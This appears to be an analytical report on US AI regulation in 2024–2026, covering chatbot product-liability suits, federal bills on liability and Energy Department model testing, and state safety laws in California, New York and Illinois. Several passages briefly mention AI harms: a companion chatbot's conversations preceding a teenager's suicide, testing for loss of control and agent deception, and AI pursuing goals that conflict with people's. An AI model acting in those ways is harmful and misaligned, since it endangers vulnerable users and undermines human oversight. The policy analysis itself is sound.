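Lawyers compared chatbots to products before senators did. In October 2024 Megan Garcia, a Florida mother, sued the chatbot company Character.AI after her 14-year-old son killed himself following months of conversations with one of its characters. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed claims about the app's design to proceed under product liability law, but not claims about the ideas it expressed. Lawyers had already made the same distinction between design and content in cases against social media companies. Garcia and the companies she sued agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective.

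Garcia and other parents testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 September 2025. Thirteen days later, Hawley and Richard Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would define AI systems as products and let people, state attorneys general and the federal government sue the developers. A developer could be liable for an unsafe design, an inadequate warning or a broken promise about what the product does. Companies couldn't use their terms of service to avoid liability, and states could keep stronger laws.

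In this case the comparison did suggest the remedy, because product law already allows lawsuits. But the senators also had other reasons to choose lawsuits. Hawley had been asking for a right to sue since May 2023, when he was comparing AI to the atom bomb, and the Judiciary Committee handles liability. The product comparison gave the remedy he already wanted a better legal basis.

A ladder is defective if its rungs break in normal use, and an engineer can usually explain how a stronger one would have held. It is harder to say what a safer chatbot would have told a particular teenager. Juries would have to compare the chatbot with designs that, for example, end a conversation about suicide or refuse to play a romantic partner for a child. That is possible, and the bill's supporters would say that companies already test such alternatives. But the more a claim concerns a chatbot's words rather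 than its features, the more likely a judge is to treat it as a claim about speech. The bill also leaves out what Smith had called pre-release review, since product liability usually starts with an injury.

State legislators were quicker, and they borrowed from several places:

| Law or bill | What the chatbot resembles | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 (signed October 2025) | Social media | Reminders to minors every three hours to take a break; a plan for users who mention suicide; lawsuits |
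| New York's companion law (in force November 2025) | A person, with a risk of confusion | Regular notices that the user isn't talking to a human; a plan for suicidal users |
| Illinois therapy law (August 2025) | An unlicensed therapist | A ban on AI providing therapy; fines of up to $10,000 |
| GUARD Act (US Senate bill, October 2025) | Goods that shops can't sell to children | Age checks and a ban on companion chatbots for minors |

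The legislative texts don't state these comparisons, but some of the borrowing is easy to see. California's three-hour interval matches the one in the social media warning law that Newsom signed at the same time. Illinois could use an existing profession's licensing rules, so it had to decide only who may provide therapy and needed no theory of what AI is.

Newsom vetoed a stricter California bill the same day. It would have kept companion chatbots from children unless the maker could show that the chatbots wouldn't foreseeably cause certain harms. Drug makers face that kind of burden of proof but makers of most consumer products don't, so the veto kept chatbots regulated more like ordinary products. Newsom objected that the bill might in effect ban minors from using chatbots.

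### Testing at the Energy Department

On the day the AI LEAD Act appeared, Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Their 2023 framework had proposed a licence and a new agency. The bill instead proposed a test run by the Energy Department, which runs the national laboratories and looks after the country's nuclear weapons. Developers who trained a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, ten times the European Union's threshold, would have to submit it for evaluation before release or pay at least $1 million a day.

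After the tests for weaponisation and loss of control, the department would propose permanent rules to Congress, along with options for handling superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human abilities in every area. Those options could include nationalisation, which no senator had proposed at the 2023 hearings. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

The bill's choice of agency depends on a resemblance to nuclear work, though the bill doesn't describe a model as a reactor. The department has classified buildings, staff with security clearances and experts who can judge whether a chatbot's advice on bomb design is accurate. It is less obviously qualified to judge deception by a software agent, or the biological risks that other agencies study. Practical needs explain the choice about as well as the comparison does, since a committee that never thought of reactors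 would still want secret facilities and powerful computers. But if the sponsors had thought of AI mainly as a consumer product, the natural choice would have been a civilian agency, such as the one that sets product standards.

Within one day in September, Hawley sponsored a bill that treated AI like a toaster and another that treated it more like weapons material, which shows that he was not firmly attached to either comparison. The bills are compatible because one covers injuries to individuals and the other covers disasters too large for a court to compensate.

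### California, New York and Illinois

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice on the most advanced models. In their June 2025 report, they openly drew on the experience of earlier industries. They noted that tobacco and oil companies had withheld damaging research, and they recommended transparency under the old arms-control slogan "trust but verify". For incident reporting, they drew on aviation, medicine and computer security, where people report failures so that others can avoid them.

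SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, followed much of that advice. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks if they have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must also report serious incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law protects employees who raise concerns, and it does not require anyone to get permission before releasing a model.

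Some duties came from the AI industry's own practices. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published frameworks describing which dangerous abilities they would test for and what they would do if they found them, and SB 53 made that practice a legal requirement. Anthropic endorsed the bill. Nearly every bill in Congress on gene splicing would likewise have enforced rules that biologists had already written. Laws based on an industry's own rules are easier to pass, but they can preserve the gaps in those rules.

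The other two laws built on California's:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Notable duty | Incident reports within 15 days; protection for whistleblowers | Incident reports within 72 hours | Independent audits every year from 2028 |
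| Closest older rule | Incident reporting in aviation and medicine | Cybersecurity reporting by banks | Audits of listed companies |

New York's legislature had passed a stronger bill in June 2025, which would have barred companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul had that ban removed and brought the text closer to California's before signing it, days after Trump's order against state AI laws. The final version puts a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, which since 2017 has required banks and insurers to report serious cyberattacks within 72 hours. The AI law also has a 72-hour deadline, but this may be a coincidence, because the deadline was in the bill before legislators chose that department, and European data protection law uses 72 hours too.

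Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of large AI developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The familiar model is finance, where companies that sell shares to the public must hire an outside accountant to check their books. Detailed common standards and federal oversight of financial auditors took decades to develop. Since 2002, a federal board has inspected the firms that audit listed companies and limited the other services those firms can sell to the companies they audit. AI auditors agree much less about what counts as passing. They can already check whether a company did the tests it promised, but judging whether those tests were good enough is much harder.

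On this evidence, analogies influenced the details of California's reporting rules more than the decision to require reports. Newsom's veto had ruled out a stricter approach, and the companies were willing to accept public reporting. Legislators then used analogies to aviation, medicine and tobacco to decide what companies should report and to justify making the reports public.

### Metaphors in the states' committee reports

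Many states set up committees to study AI before writing laws. To find these committees, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, ran up to 64 Google searches for each of the 50 states and checked the first ten results. They found committees in 31 states, 18 of which had published reports of 5 to 100 pages. Three researchers developed a set of codes from seven randomly chosen reports, and one of them applied it to all 18. The team scored how fully each report discussed benefits and risks in nine areas, then compared the risks with a large catalogue of AI risks from academic literature.

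The reports discussed benefits more fully than risks. None mentioned the risk of AI pursuing goals that conflict with people's, which appeared in 48 per cent of the academic sources. Industry also often dominated the advice. New Jersey's committee consulted 35 outsiders, of whom 19 came from companies and three from civic groups.

Migineishvili and colleagues concluded that many committees relied on "inconsistent metaphors". Illinois compared generative AI to electricity and the internal combustion engine, and Massachusetts compared it to the space race, while other states chose the internet or the industrial revolution. The researchers suggest that comparing AI to the internet would lead to rules on open standards, consumer rights and data protection, as in the net neutrality dispute, and that comparing it to the space race would lead to public investment and a focus on national security.

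The evidence for this part is thin because the paper doesn't count the metaphors or match them with each committee's recommendations. Its own account suggests that the choice of metaphor made little difference, since states that used different ones asked for similar things, such as AI education, risk assessments and human oversight. Cruz's hearing is also a counterexample to the prediction about the internet comparison, which he used to argue against state rules, including rules that protect consumers.

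The committee reports also come only from states that chose to study AI, and the researchers interviewed no officials. For California, they used a 2023 report on generative AI, not the 2025 report that led to SB 53. The finding that committees neglected catastrophic risks is accurate for the sample but a poor basis for predicting state law, because three of the largest states wrote laws about those risks.

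### One technology in many categories

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues that this variety of analogies is the problem, and calls it an "analogy trap". Treating AI as a product, a platform or infrastructure brings in a different body of rules each time, and the rules overlap and conflict. The article proposes that lawmakers treat some advanced AI systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, the state and businesses, because these systems make decisions and shape choices. The proposal doesn't require the systems to be conscious or to have legal personality.

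American law in 2026 applied several analogies to AI at once, so one chatbot could be a product in a Florida court, an unlicensed therapist in Illinois and a reportable hazard in California. The proposed replacement, which asks legislators to think of an AI system as something like a company or a government department, is also an analogy. Overlap is not always a failure. A car is subject to safety standards, emission limits, liability law and rules on who may drive it, and most people would object to dropping any of these for the sake of consistency. Problems arise when one comparison removes the remedies available under the others, as the internet comparison nearly did in 2025.

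Members of Congress have since begun to speak about AI in more frightening terms. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Dave Min's office, describes a House Oversight subcommittee roundtable on 16 April 2026, soon after Anthropic limited access to its Mythos model because of the model's hacking ability. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, called one company's automated factories the closest thing to Star Trek he had ever seen. Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, doubted that Congress would act and imagined that in ten years "the house is on fire". Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether the country might be "engineering our own destruction" as it competed in the AI race.

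Crane's question presented the race as a source of danger, whereas Cruz had used it as a reason to clear obstacles. But images of burning houses and self-destruction don't point to a particular agency, statute or test, so members could still favor anything from a ban to more study. Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, told them he didn't think AI would kill us, and recommended serious federal funding for safety research. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, used the race to argue for regulation, saying the country could lose its lead over its rivals if Congress didn't deal with the security risks.
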